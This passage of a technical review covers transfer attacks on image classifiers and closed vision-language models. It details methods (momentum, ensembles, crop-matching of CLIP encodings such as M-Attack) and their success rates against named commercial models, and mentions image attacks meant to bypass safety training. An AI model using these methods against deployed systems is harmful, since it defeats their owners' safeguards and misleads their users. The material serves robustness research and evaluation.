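The real maps follow this pattern. Maps from standard classifiers look like noise spread over the whole image, and their similarity to any other classifier's map is close to zero. Maps from adversarially trained classifiers concentrate on the object in the picture, and every pair has a positive similarity, even across different architectures. Adversarial examples also transfer best between classifiers with similar maps.

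This could explain why transfer from a standard network to an adversarially trained one is much rarer than the reverse. Changes made on the standard network lie mostly in parts of the image where the adversarially trained network is insensitive, while changes made on the adversarially trained network concentrate on the object, which the standard network also uses. Awad and colleagues saw a similar contrast using a different measure of which pixels matter. To classify a picture of an ostrich, an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied on feather texture and patches of background.

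The maps are weaker evidence for the cause of transfer. Adversarial training shrinks gradients in general, so a fixed threshold will produce more zeros for adversarially trained classifiers, whichever parts of the input they are sensitive to. Smaller gradients alone would not make the remaining entries agree in sign, but the comparison covers only four adversarially trained classifiers.

### Why two recent studies give such different rates

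Awad and colleagues report far more transfer between adversarially trained models than Wang, Zheng and colleagues do. Awad's group used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, momentum integrated gradients, averages the gradient over 20 copies of the image that range from nearly black to full brightness. The table gives the targets' mean accuracy on 2,000 ImageNet images at a budget of 16/255.

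| Examples made on | Adversarially trained targets | Standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.3% | 78.3% |
| Standard surrogates | 48.09% | 32.88% |
| Adversarially trained surrogates | 13.16% | 26.58% |

Attacks through adversarially trained surrogates lowered the accuracy of both groups of targets by about 51 percentage points. The adversarially trained targets ended with lower accuracy partly because they were less accurate before the attack. They lost only 16 points to attacks through standard surrogates, so a test with standard surrogates alone would have made them look much safer than they were.

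The budgets account for much of the difference between the two studies. Awad and colleagues trained their models against changes of 2/255 but ran the transfer attack at 16/255. Direct PGD at 5/255 had already reduced the accuracy of their 36 trained models to between 2.8% and 12.8%. The transfer attack therefore broke models that had little resistance left at about a third of its budget, which does not refute a claim of robustness at 2/255.

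Wang, Zheng and colleagues took their trained classifiers from RobustBench, which tests ImageNet models at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and used the same budget in their main experiment. When they raised it to 16/255, the mean transfer rate between trained classifiers rose from 5.8% to 37.2%. The remaining gap may come from the weaker training and different attack in the other study.

Papernot and colleagues had seen the same dependence in 2016. They adversarially trained MNIST networks and attacked them through substitutes at a budget of 0.3. The attack succeeded on 38.54% of digits when the networks were trained at a budget of 0.15, but on only 1.31% when they were trained at 0.3.

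The perturbation budget may also explain why studies disagree about the best surrogate for an undefended target. Fenaux and colleagues found undefended surrogates much better at 4/255 and 8/255, while Awad and colleagues found adversarially trained ones slightly better at 16/255. PGD fooled the adversarially trained Swin-B itself on only 32.4% of images at 4/255, but on 92.4% at 16/255. A robust surrogate is too hard to attack at a small budget, but this matters less as the budget grows.

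### Slightly robust surrogates

Earlier work had found a compromise between ease of attack and likeness to the target. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) used ResNet-50 surrogates adversarially trained with different L2 budgets. They ran a targeted attack at 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet images and counted how often undefended target models gave the chosen wrong label. CLIP, the last target in the table, was trained to match images with captions, not specifically to predict ImageNet labels.

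| Surrogate's training budget (L2) | VGG-16 | Vision transformer | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard training) | 40.0% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 78.8% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| 1 | 62.4% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Training the surrogate with an L2 budget of only 0.1 nearly doubled the success rate on VGG-16. By comparison, a change of 4/255 to every value of such an image has an L2 norm of about 6.1. Against the convolutional targets, success fell again as the surrogate became more robust. Springer and colleagues suggest that a very robust surrogate does not use many of the non-robust features that undefended targets rely on, so an attack on it does not change those features. Against adversarially trained targets, success kept rising as the surrogate became more robust.

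Zhang, Hu and colleagues attribute the rise and fall in transfer to two opposing effects of adversarial training. It makes the surrogate's loss smoother, which helps transfer, but turns its gradient away from those of undefended models, which hinders it. They measured both effects at a range of training budgets. Smoothness improved quickly at small budgets and then levelled off, while gradient alignment kept declining, so transfer peaks at an intermediate budget.

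If this is right, an attacker should look for a surrogate that is smooth but whose gradients still align with those of other models. One training method combined sharpness-aware minimisation, which kept gradients well aligned, with a penalty on how strongly the outputs react to changes in the input. On CIFAR-10 at 4/255, adversarial examples from surrogates trained this way fooled the ResNet-50 target 83.1% of the time, compared with 59.0% for adversarially trained surrogates and 54.3% for standard ones.

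### When the attacker does not know whether the target is defended

Fenaux and colleagues treat the choice of surrogate as a game in which the attacker wants a high error rate on the target and the defender wants a low one. The average error rates on ImageNet for VNI-FGSM, one of their stronger attacks, were as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
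| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

The attacker does best with a surrogate that matches the target, whether defended or undefended. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended should use a defended surrogate about 95% of the time and an undefended one otherwise, which gives an expected error rate of 36.07% against either target. If the defender announces that the model is defended, the attacker always uses a defended surrogate and the error rate rises to 36.41%. Hiding whether the model is defended therefore lowers the error rate by about a third of a percentage point here, and by at most 1.04 points for any of the nine attacks on either dataset.

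## Making examples that survive the change of model

The transfer rate also depends on how the attacker attacks the surrogate. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), an account of a 2017 contest, reports that anywhere from a few percent to almost 100% of examples transfer, depending on the surrogate, the target and the data. Plain PGD tends to have a transfer rate near the bottom of that range, and researchers have since published more than a hundred ways to improve on it.

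### Overfitting to the surrogate

PGD fits an adversarial example to every detail of the surrogate's loss, including details that no other model shares. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) compares this to overfitting, where the example corresponds to the model and the surrogate to the training data. An example that fools only the surrogate is like a model that has memorised its training set.

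They made examples on Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and tested them on other undefended networks. The table gives the share of images that each network got wrong.

| Attack | Inception v3 (surrogate) | Inception v4 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 72.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Ten steps | 100.0% | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0% | 48.8% | 35.6% |

A ten-step attack fools the surrogate more often than a one-step attack does, but it fools other models less often. Adding more steps doesn't fix this. In *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) ran PGD on a ResNet-50 for 10, 20 and 40 steps, and the mean success rates on ten other networks were 13.4%, 14.1% and 13.7%, respectively.

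Most remedies average several gradients, and a hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part has length 0.6 and is shared by all models. The other has length 0.8, is unique to the model, and is perpendicular to every other model's unique part. The cosine between two models' gradients is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If an attacker averages the gradients of four surrogates, the shared part keeps its length of 0.6, while the unique parts partly cancel and shrink to 0.8/√4 = 0.4. The average has length 0.72, so its cosine with a fifth model's gradient is 0.36/0.72 = 0.50. By the first-order formula, the attacker now achieves 50% of the white-box rise in loss instead of 36%. With more surrogates, the cosine would approach 0.6. Averaging near-identical gradients helps little, because only the parts that differ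 between them cancel.

### Averaging over steps and over nearby points

The cheapest gradients to average are the ones that the attack has already computed. Momentum keeps a running total of them and steps in the direction of its sign:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\|_1} \qquad\qquad x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\right)$$

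The total starts at zero. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm stops one step with a large gradient from dominating the rest, and μ sets how much of the old total is kept at each step. Dong, Liao and colleagues found that examples transferred best with μ = 1, which makes the total a plain sum of all the normalised gradients so far.

Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 over four steps. Plain PGD moves the value up twice, down once and up again, for a net change of two steps. With momentum, the value moves up all four times because the running total stays positive, at 0.3, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.7. The brief reversal may have been a quirk of the surrogate, and momentum prevents it from changing the direction of the step. Dong, Liao and colleagues also mention that steadier directions produce a larger overall change in the L2 norm, which may itself help transfer.

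Later methods also average gradients at several points near the current attempt. They look for places where the surrogate's loss stays high all around, since a narrow peak probably has no counterpart in another model. One of them, reverse adversarial perturbation, makes this explicit by maximising the lowest loss in a small neighbourhood of radius ρ:

$$\max_{x' \in x+\mathcal{S}} \;\; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \rho} \; L(\theta, x'+n, y)$$

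### Averaging over altered copies of the image

Another family changes the image before it enters the surrogate. At each step, the attacker makes $m$ altered copies of the current attempt, computes a gradient through each alteration $T_i$, and uses the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla_x L(\theta, T_i(x^t), y)$$

A network that receives a shifted or shrunken image computes a different function of the original pixels. Shifted or shrunken copies therefore behave a little like extra surrogates, though each one requires another gradient computation. Patterns that work only at one exact alignment tend to cancel across the copies.

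The diverse-inputs method (DIM) resizes the image by a new random amount at every step and pads it back to full size. Other methods darken the image, blend in a little of a photograph from another class, or cut the image into blocks that they shuffle and rotate. The translation-invariant attack of 2019 blurs a single gradient to approximate the average gradient over many shifted copies of the image, which saves most of the computation. It was designed for defended targets. Against undefended vision transformers, it succeeded 18.5% of the time in the benchmark described below, compared with 22.8% for momentum alone.

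### Averaging over several surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, attacked several networks at once. To produce a chosen label $t$, they minimised the first loss below, where $F_k$ is the softmax output of surrogate $k$ and the weights $w_k$ sum to 1. Dong, Liao and colleagues instead averaged the logits $Z_k$ and then applied softmax once. Their untargeted attack maximised the second loss.

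$$-\log\left(\sum_k w_k F_k(x')_t\right) \qquad\qquad -\log\,\mathrm{softmax}\left(\sum_k w_k Z_k(x')\right)_y$$

The rest of the PGD loop stays the same. In a test on four networks, Dong, Liao and colleagues made adversarial examples on three and tested them on the fourth. Examples made by averaging the three networks' logits fooled Inception v3 on 87.9% of images, compared with 83.3% for averaging probabilities and 81.9% for averaging losses. The order was the same when each of the other three networks was the target. The team won both attack contests in 2017 by combining momentum with ensembles, using eight networks in the untargeted contest.

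Training many surrogates takes a lot of computation, so several methods derive them from one. *LGV* (2022) introduced the extra-training attack mentioned in the previous section, which saves four copies of the network in each of ten epochs, yielding 40 surrogates for less than 7.7% of the original training computation. More Bayesian Attack (MBA) samples surrogates from an estimated distribution over the network's parameters. Ghost Networks switches off random parts of a single network and generally does worse than separate networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute this to the lack of diversity among its members, which fits the cancellation argument.

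### Changing what the attack maximises

Cross-entropy depends only on the surrogate's final output, where networks differ most in how they combine evidence. An attack can instead maximise the change in an intermediate layer, whose features networks are more likely to share. The intermediate-level attack starts with a finished adversarial example and adjusts its pixels to push one chosen layer's activations further from their values for the original image.

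Not every feature matters to the label, so later methods weight features by importance. The feature importance-aware attack masks random parts of the image, computes the gradient of the output with respect to each feature, and averages these gradients over many random masks. A feature with a consistently large gradient probably reflects the object rather than a quirk of the surrogate, so the attack suppresses it. Much of the later work in this family looks for better weights.

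### Altering the surrogate, or training a generator

An attacker can also change how gradients flow through the surrogate without changing its predictions. In a residual network such as ResNet-50, each block adds a correction $f(z)$ to its input $z$, so the gradient through the block is $1 + f'(z)$. The skip gradient method (SGM) shrinks the second term, so a larger share of the gradient bypasses $f$. Linear backpropagation computes the gradient as if the surrogate's ReLU units weren't there, since they normally block the gradient wherever their input is negative.

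Other methods retrain the surrogate. The distribution-relevant attack (DRA) fine-tunes it so that its gradient points towards regions where images of a class become more or less common in the data. The slightly robust surrogates described in the previous section are another example of this approach.

An attacker can also train a generator, a second network that turns an image into a perturbation that fools the surrogate. Once trained, the generator needs only one pass for each new image, with no iterative loop. Because it has to work for thousands of images, it can't rely on the quirks of any single one. Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (LTP) trains its generator to push the surrogate's internal features for the perturbed image as far as possible from those for the clean image.

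### Tuning the start, the change and the surrogate together

Most of these methods adjust only one part of the attack. Liu, Guo and Gao jointly tune the search's starting point, the perturbation, and the surrogate's parameters.

1. From the current starting point, the attack takes a few steps that raise the surrogate's loss. At each step it also adjusts the surrogate's parameters to lower the loss on both the altered and the original images, a brief form of adversarial training.
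2. It tests the resulting perturbation on a second model and estimates how a different starting point would have raised that model's loss.
3. It moves the starting point accordingly, restores the surrogate's original parameters and repeats from step 1.
4. After two or three rounds, it runs an ordinary ten-step attack from the starting point it has learned.

The second model can be another network that the attacker owns, such as Inception v3, or a randomly varied version of the surrogate. With plain PGD as the final attack, the mean success rate on the ten targets rose from 13.7% for 40 steps of PGD alone to 18.6%. Liu, Guo and Gao report this as a 41.45% improvement, which is the average of the relative gains; the absolute gain is about five percentage points.

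A stronger baseline, momentum with diverse inputs, reached 39.5%. The full version of their method, which keeps adapting the surrogate in step 4, raised this to 49.3% without a second architecture, but took 1.6 seconds per image instead of 0.35. The extra computation doesn't explain all of the gain, since in a separate test that allowed every method 40 backward passes, PGD averaged 8.0% and theirs 15.0%.

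### One benchmark for all six families

Success rates from separate papers are hard to compare because the models, images and settings differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues reran more than a hundred attacks in 2026 under a common protocol. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 16/255, ten steps for iterative untargeted attacks, and ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless a method required otherwise. They sorted the attacks into the six families above.

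The table shows representative results. The last column is the mean over four vision transformers, none of which served as a surrogate. The ensembles used four convolutional networks, including VGG-16, so their VGG-16 results are in brackets.

| Family | Method | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Single step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Gradient | Ten steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 12.3% |
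| Gradient | Momentum | 99.9% | 57.9% | 22.8% |
| Gradient | MEF, which seeks flat regions of high loss | 99.3% | 95.3% | 81.6% |
| Altered copies | DIM | 98.7% | 71.0% | 40.5% |
| Altered copies | OPS, which mixes many alterations with random noise | 99.8% | 98.8% | 94.8% |
| Objective | P2FA, which perturbs important features | 100.0% | 97.9% | 69.5% |
| Altered surrogate | SGM | 100.0% | 73.2% | 33.9% |
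| Altered surrogate | DRA | 94.3% | 96.8% | 82.0% |
| Generator | LTP | 99.6% | 99.8% | 78.9% |
| Several surrogates | Plain average of four | 99.4% | (100.0%) | 54.4% |
| Several surrogates | MBA | 99.8% | (99.9%) | 71.0% |

An attack's success on the surrogate barely predicts how well it transfers. Nine of the ten iterative attacks in the table fooled ResNet-50 on about 98% of images or more, yet their success rates on the transformers range from 12.3% to 94.8%. Adding three surrogates to the momentum attack more than doubled its success on transformers, from 22.8% to 54.4%, but the best methods with a single surrogate did better.

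The choice of method mattered much less against an adversarially trained target. It misclassified 39.7% of the images under the plain ten-step attack and 40.6% with momentum, so much of that error probably has little to do with the attack. OPS raised the error to 60.9% and DRA to 70.8%. All these rates are for a large budget and fall steeply at smaller ones.

The generator results should be read with some caution. Three of the seven generators fooled VGG-16 about 20 percentage points more often than ResNet-50, which would be odd if they had all been trained to attack ResNet-50. Wang, Ge and colleagues also advise against ranking one family above another, because an attacker can combine them.

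### Unfair comparisons

Tests under the common protocol showed that some methods had looked like progress only because their designers left out strong rivals. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using gradients at nearby points, fooled the transformers on 46.7% of images. AI-FGTM, a later gradient method, reached 21.4%, which is below ordinary momentum. Several papers on attacks that use altered copies of an image compared them only with gradient methods, which are generally weaker. DEM, an early attack that uses an ensemble of resized copies, reached 65.3% on the transformers, while the later MaskBlock reached 28.3%.

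Some differences in results come from details that papers rarely discuss. Wang, Ge and colleagues note that the newer pretrained weights in a popular software library make ResNets more robust than the old ones, so two studies can attack the same architecture with different weights and get different results. Many researchers test examples with unrounded pixel values, although an image file can store only whole numbers. Attacks that average over dozens of copies use far more computation than the baselines they beat, and the review recommends reporting how much they use.

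Using only undefended surrogates is another source of error. In Fenaux and colleagues' attacker–defender game, letting the attacker choose a defended surrogate increased the target's expected loss of accuracy by 12.58 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet. That is 3.73 and 2.15 times the loss with undefended surrogates alone. *Defense That Attacks* suggests also reporting how readily examples made on a new model fool other models.

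### Why a chosen label is harder

A targeted example transfers only if it lies in a region where both the surrogate and the target model assign the chosen label, whereas an untargeted one only has to leave the correct label's region.

Liu, Chen and colleagues compared untargeted and targeted examples on five ImageNet networks in 2016. Untargeted examples made on one network fooled the others 61% to 95% of the time, but targeted examples produced the chosen label on another network at most 4% of the time. The root-mean-square change to an image was large, about 23 of 255 brightness steps. When they made targeted examples on four networks together, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of images, with changes of about 30 steps.

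They also mapped the labels each network assigned around one photograph, on a plane through the image spanned by VGG-16's gradient and a random direction. The boundaries of the correct label lined up closely across the networks, which helps untargeted attacks transfer. Further out, the networks disagreed about which wrong label applied. Each network assigned only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels anywhere on the plane, so most labels were unavailable as targets there.

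Zeng, Cui and colleagues, in *Everywhere Attack* (2025), point out that networks can rely on different parts of an image for the same label. They altered a photograph so that VGG-16 would label it "marmoset", and the evidence for that label appeared in the lower part of a flower crown. ResNet-50 relied on the lower right of the image for the same label, and there was no evidence of a marmoset there. This mismatch matters less for untargeted attacks, because networks tend to rely on the same regions to recognise the object actually present.

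Their remedy is to spread the evidence for the target label across the whole image. At each step, they divide the image into 16 blocks, pick nine at random, place each on a blank background and attack these nine images together with the whole one. The share of ResNet-50's region of interest that VGG-16's region covered rose from 0.378 to 0.645. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, adding this method to a standard attack raised its mean targeted success rate on four other networks from 21.1% to 36.8%. When the attacker always chose the label that seemed least likely for the image, the rate rose from 11.3% to 30.8%.

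### More steps and a different loss

Untargeted attacks gain little after about ten steps, and researchers long used just as few for targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) showed in *On Success and Simplicity* that stopping so early had made targeted transfer look harder than it is. In tests reported in *Logit Margin Matters* (2023), their attack succeeded on one pair of networks 31.4% of the time after 20 steps, 64.0% after 100 and 71.8% after 300. On a less favourable pair, the success rate rose only from 0.3% to 1.3%.

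Zhao and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss with $-Z(x')_t$, the negative of the logit of the chosen wrong label $t$. As in the distillation example, the derivative of cross-entropy with respect to that logit is the label's probability minus 1, so it shrinks from nearly −1 to −0.01 as the surrogate's probability for $t$ rises to 99%. The derivative of the new loss is always −1, so the attack keeps raising the logit long after the surrogate has misclassified the input. The result resembles a high-confidence adversarial example.

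The shrinking derivative may not be the whole explanation, because a step that uses only the sign of the gradient ignores its size unless the values round to zero. The gradients of the two losses also differ in direction, because cross-entropy both raises the chosen label's logit and lowers the other labels' logits, while the logit loss only raises the chosen one.

### Current targeted rates

Wang, Ge and colleagues ran several attacks, using ten steps when any wrong label would do and 300 when the attack had to produce a chosen label. All five attacks in the table use altered copies of the image, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

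| Method | VGG-16, any wrong label | VGG-16, chosen label | ViT, any wrong label | ViT, chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STM | 90.2% | 14.9% | 56.7% | 3.4% |
| BSR | 96.8% | 27.2% | 54.3% | 4.4% |
| DeCoWA | 98.7% | 20.7% | 59.8% | 7.2% |
| OPS | 98.8% | 19.7% | 90.6% | 13.0% |
| L2T | 95.1% | 80.5% | 63.2% | 41.5% |

The first four methods lose most of their success when the attack must produce a chosen label. L2T, which learns which alterations to combine at each step, loses far less. The review calls Everywhere Attack the best targeted method of this kind, but in the review's own results it succeeds 64.2% of the time on VGG-16 and 23.0% on ViT, well behind L2T. M3D, a generator trained against two models that are themselves trained to disagree, reached 89.2% on VGG-16 and 32.5% on ViT.

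These rates still depend heavily on the setup. When Zhao and colleagues' logit attack was run on ResNet-50, the resulting images made a version of VGG-16 predict the chosen label 61.9% of the time in Zeng and colleagues' experiments but only 22.8% in the review, although both used a perturbation limit of 16/255. In the review, the attack succeeded on ResNet-50 itself only 57.2% of the time, so more robust pretrained weights may explain part of the gap.

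Nearly every targeted attack in the review succeeded on at most 0.3% of images against the adversarially trained network. OPS was the exception and succeeded on 45.2%, more than twice its rate on undefended VGG-16.

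## Transfer to large vision-language models

A large vision-language model takes in an image with a written question or instruction and answers in text. Many of the best-known ones are closed, meaning the owner offers them as an online service and keeps the parameters secret. An attacker can't train a comparable system, but can download open models that resemble one part of it.

### From the image to the answer

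Most large vision-language models have three parts in sequence, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, called an encoding. A projector converts the encoding into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer. The language model never receives the pixels, so if a small change to a photograph of a dog gives it the encoding of a harbour, the answer will probably describe a harbour.

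Many systems encode images with CLIP, an open model trained to match images with captions. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the same version of CLIP, while Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL each have their own encoder. An attacker targeting a closed model has to hope that its encoder represents images much as the open ones do.

The attacker chooses a goal image $x_{\text{goal}}$, which shows what the model should describe, and changes the original image $x$ to bring the two encodings together:

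$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\;\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\left(f_j(x+\delta),\,f_j(x_{\text{goal}})\right)$$

Here the surrogates $f_1$ to $f_m$ are open encoders. Suppose an encoder encodes the dog image as (3, 0, 1) and the harbour image as (0, 3, 1). The cosine similarity of these encodings is 0.1. If the attack moves the dog image's encoding to (1, 3, 1), its cosine similarity is 0.95 with the harbour encoding and 0.38 with the original dog encoding.

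### Success against closed models

In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked closed models through three versions of CLIP. Their method, M-Attack, has four steps.

1. Cut a random crop, covering at least half the area, from both the altered image and the goal image, and enlarge both crops to full size.
2. Compute the cosine between the two crops' encodings in each CLIP model and average the results.
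3. Take one PGD step that raises this average.
4. Repeat with new crops, 300 times in all.

The crops matter because matching whole images overfits to the surrogates. Whole-image matching brought the encodings closest together on the open models but had the lowest success rate on the closed ones. Using crops makes the attack put recognisable details of the goal image into many parts of the picture. Earlier attacks left a nearly uniform pattern of noise, and when they failed on GPT-4o, 6% to 21% of the answers were vague descriptions such as "blurry" or "abstract".

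Li and colleagues had the closed model describe both the altered image and the goal image. A language model then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and any score above 0.3 counted as a success. The table gives the success rates for 100 images.

| Closed model | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 82% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 46% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 5% | 29% |

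At 16/255, the attack also succeeded on 95% of images with GPT-4.5 and 94% with o1, but on only 37% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models that reason before they answer resisted the attack no better than their ordinary counterparts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because the models reason in text, after the same vision components have processed the image.

A threshold of 0.3 is lenient. A stricter test used keywords that people had listed for each goal image, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's descriptions contained at least half of the keywords for 54% of the altered images, and all of them for only 13%. So the attacker can usually change the subject of the description but has much less control over its details.

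### The newest models

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested M-Attack and a revised version on newer models. They kept the threshold of 0.3 and used GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. The first three columns of results are for a budget of 16/255.

| Closed model | M-Attack, 100 images | Revised attack, 100 images | Revised attack, 1,000 images | Revised attack at 4/255, 100 images |
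|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 53% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 52% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 97% | 57% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 88% | 20% |

The results for 1,000 images are more reliable than those for 100. With 100 images, the revised attack on GPT-6 Luna scored 76% in one result and 58% in another at the same budget. A much simpler attack through a single encoder scored at most 5% on any of the six models, so the judge rarely counts an unrelated description as a success.

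Newer models can be easier or harder to attack than older ones. Between the 2025 and 2026 tests, M-Attack's success rate fell from about 95% to between 24% and 40% on OpenAI's models, but rose from 29% to 85% on Anthropic's Sonnet models. The two tests used different judges, but that is unlikely to explain large changes in opposite directions.

In the original attack, gradients from successive crops were almost perpendicular even when the crops overlapped heavily. This happened because many encoders are transformers that divide an image into a fixed grid of patches, so a slight shift changes the contents of every patch. In the revised attack, Zhao, Li and colleagues average the gradient over ten crops per step, use two images similar to the goal image as additional goals, and carry gradients over from earlier steps. The cosine between successive gradients rose from near zero to about 0.2.

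The choice of open encoders also strongly affected the success rate. In a test on two older models at 16/255, a pair of CLIP encoders with 32-pixel patches fooled Claude 3.7 on 70% of images and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 59%. A pair with 14-pixel patches fooled Claude on 6% and Gemini on 92%. The final attack therefore combines encoders with patches of 14, 16 and 32 pixels. Adding two open models that are not versions of CLIP raised the success rate on GPT-6 Astra from 60% to 73%.

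Jia and colleagues match parts of the images more precisely. Their attack groups the patches of each image into ten clusters and pairs similar clusters, giving less weight to clusters without a good counterpart. They used 1,000 image pairs, a budget of 16/255 and a stricter similarity threshold of 0.5. The attack's average success rate was 75.0% over six closed models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 34.8% for M-Attack. In August 2026 they tested five newer models, and success rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash.

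Changes of 16/255 are sometimes visible. Zhao, Li and colleagues asked people to sort altered images from untouched ones, and participants recognised 42% of the altered images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. In some answers, the reasoning model o3 also described odd areas in altered images and zoomed in on them, but its final description still matched the goal image.

These success rates are for descriptions of pictures, mostly ordinary photographs. The revised attack also worked on chest X-rays, with 97% success on GPT-4o. But *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which proposes a related attack, says its method is not designed for line drawings or screenshots full of text. The method's improvement also depends on using three CLIP models together and does not appear with only one.

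### Weak transfer between encoders

Transfer looks much weaker in the experiments of Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who used a smaller perturbation budget and included adversarially trained encoders. They built four versions of LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model, with the same projector and language model but different image encoders. One encoder was standard CLIP, and the other three, FARE, TeCoA and SimCLIP, were adversarially trained. They ran plain PGD at 4/255 to make each version answer questions about images wrongly, using only questions that all four had answered correctly. The table gives the share of wrong answers, with white-box results in brackets.

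| Encoder used to make the examples | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA | SimCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | (35.0%) | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| FARE | 2.2% | (13.8%) | 7.0% | 11.6% |
| TeCoA | 0.8% | 6.4% | (13.8%) | 6.2% |
| SimCLIP | 2.4% | 11.8% | 6.0% | (12.8%) |

Examples made on standard CLIP almost never fooled the systems with robust encoders, even though the systems were otherwise the same, which should have helped the attacker. Adversarially trained classifiers showed the same pattern. Transfer rates among the robust encoders were only 6.0% to 11.8%, but that was 43% to 91% of what a white-box attack achieved. Transfer came closest to white-box success between FARE and SimCLIP, which both adapt CLIP through adversarial training without labels.

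These results are compatible with the high success rates on closed models. M-Attack also did poorly at 4/255, and it uses several encoders and a method built for transfer. The experiment included only one standard encoder, so it does not measure transfer between standard encoders. But it suggests that an attacker who relies on ordinary CLIP models would have much less success against a closed model that used an adversarially trained encoder.

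An attack on a model's confidence also transferred poorly to a separate model. Some systems accept an answer only if its confidence score is high enough. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) changed images by up to 8/255 so that the score moved while the answer stayed exactly the same. They had full access to four open models and tested seven ways of reading confidence on three sets of questions.

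Before the attack, a correct answer received a higher score than a wrong one 72% to 83% of the time (median over the seven methods). When the attacker knew which answers were correct, the attack reduced this to 9% or less for every model and set of questions, so wrong answers usually scored higher than correct ones.

Confidence scores from a separately trained model stayed reliable when the attacker had no access to that model. They became less reliable when the attacker could query it, and failed when the attacker had white-box access and could use its gradients.

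### Shared inputs and private representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* contrasts attacks on inputs with attacks on internal representations, and this contrast may explain some of these failures. Isha Gupta and colleagues prove the contrast for a simple pair of networks. The first computes $f(x) = w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the internal representation of the input and $w$ is a list of weights. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{T}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two $Q$ terms cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, and any change to the input affects both outputs equally.

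Adding the same change δ to both representations alters the first network's output by $w\cdot\delta$ but the second's by $w\cdot(Q\delta)$. For example, let $Q$ be a quarter turn anticlockwise, $\phi(x) = (2, 1)$ and $w = (1, 0)$, so the first network outputs 2. The second network then has the representation (1, −2) and the weights (0, −1), which also give 2. Adding δ = (−0.5, 0) lowers the first output to 1.5 but leaves the second at 2.

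If $Q$ is a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first network is as likely to help the second network as to harm it, and its average effect on the second is zero. The typical size of that effect is $1/\sqrt{H}$ of the effect on the first network, or about 1.6% with 4,096 dimensions. The chance that it reaches a tenth of the effect on the first is less than three in a billion.

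Real networks differ by more than a rotation, so Gupta and colleagues also ran experiments on ten ResNet-18 classifiers, trained on CIFAR-10 and differing only in their random starting points. Changes to the pixels fooled new classifiers about as often as they fooled the classifiers used to make the attack, or slightly less often. Changes to the internal activations worked on the attacked classifiers but seldom on new ones. These activation changes transferred best when made at the first layer, where the classifiers' representations have had the fewest layers over which to diverge.

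In tests of attacks meant to bypass safety training, altered text often transferred to other models, but attacks on images or internal activations mostly did not unless the models' representations matched closely.

Gupta and colleagues gave pairs of models the same inputs and measured how similar their representations were. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 between fine-tuned versions of one language model, but below 0.05 between independently developed models. No two vision-language models had similar representations of the same photographs just after the projector. The researchers conclude that images act more like changes to a model's internal representation than like text inputs, which would explain why image attacks transfer poorly.

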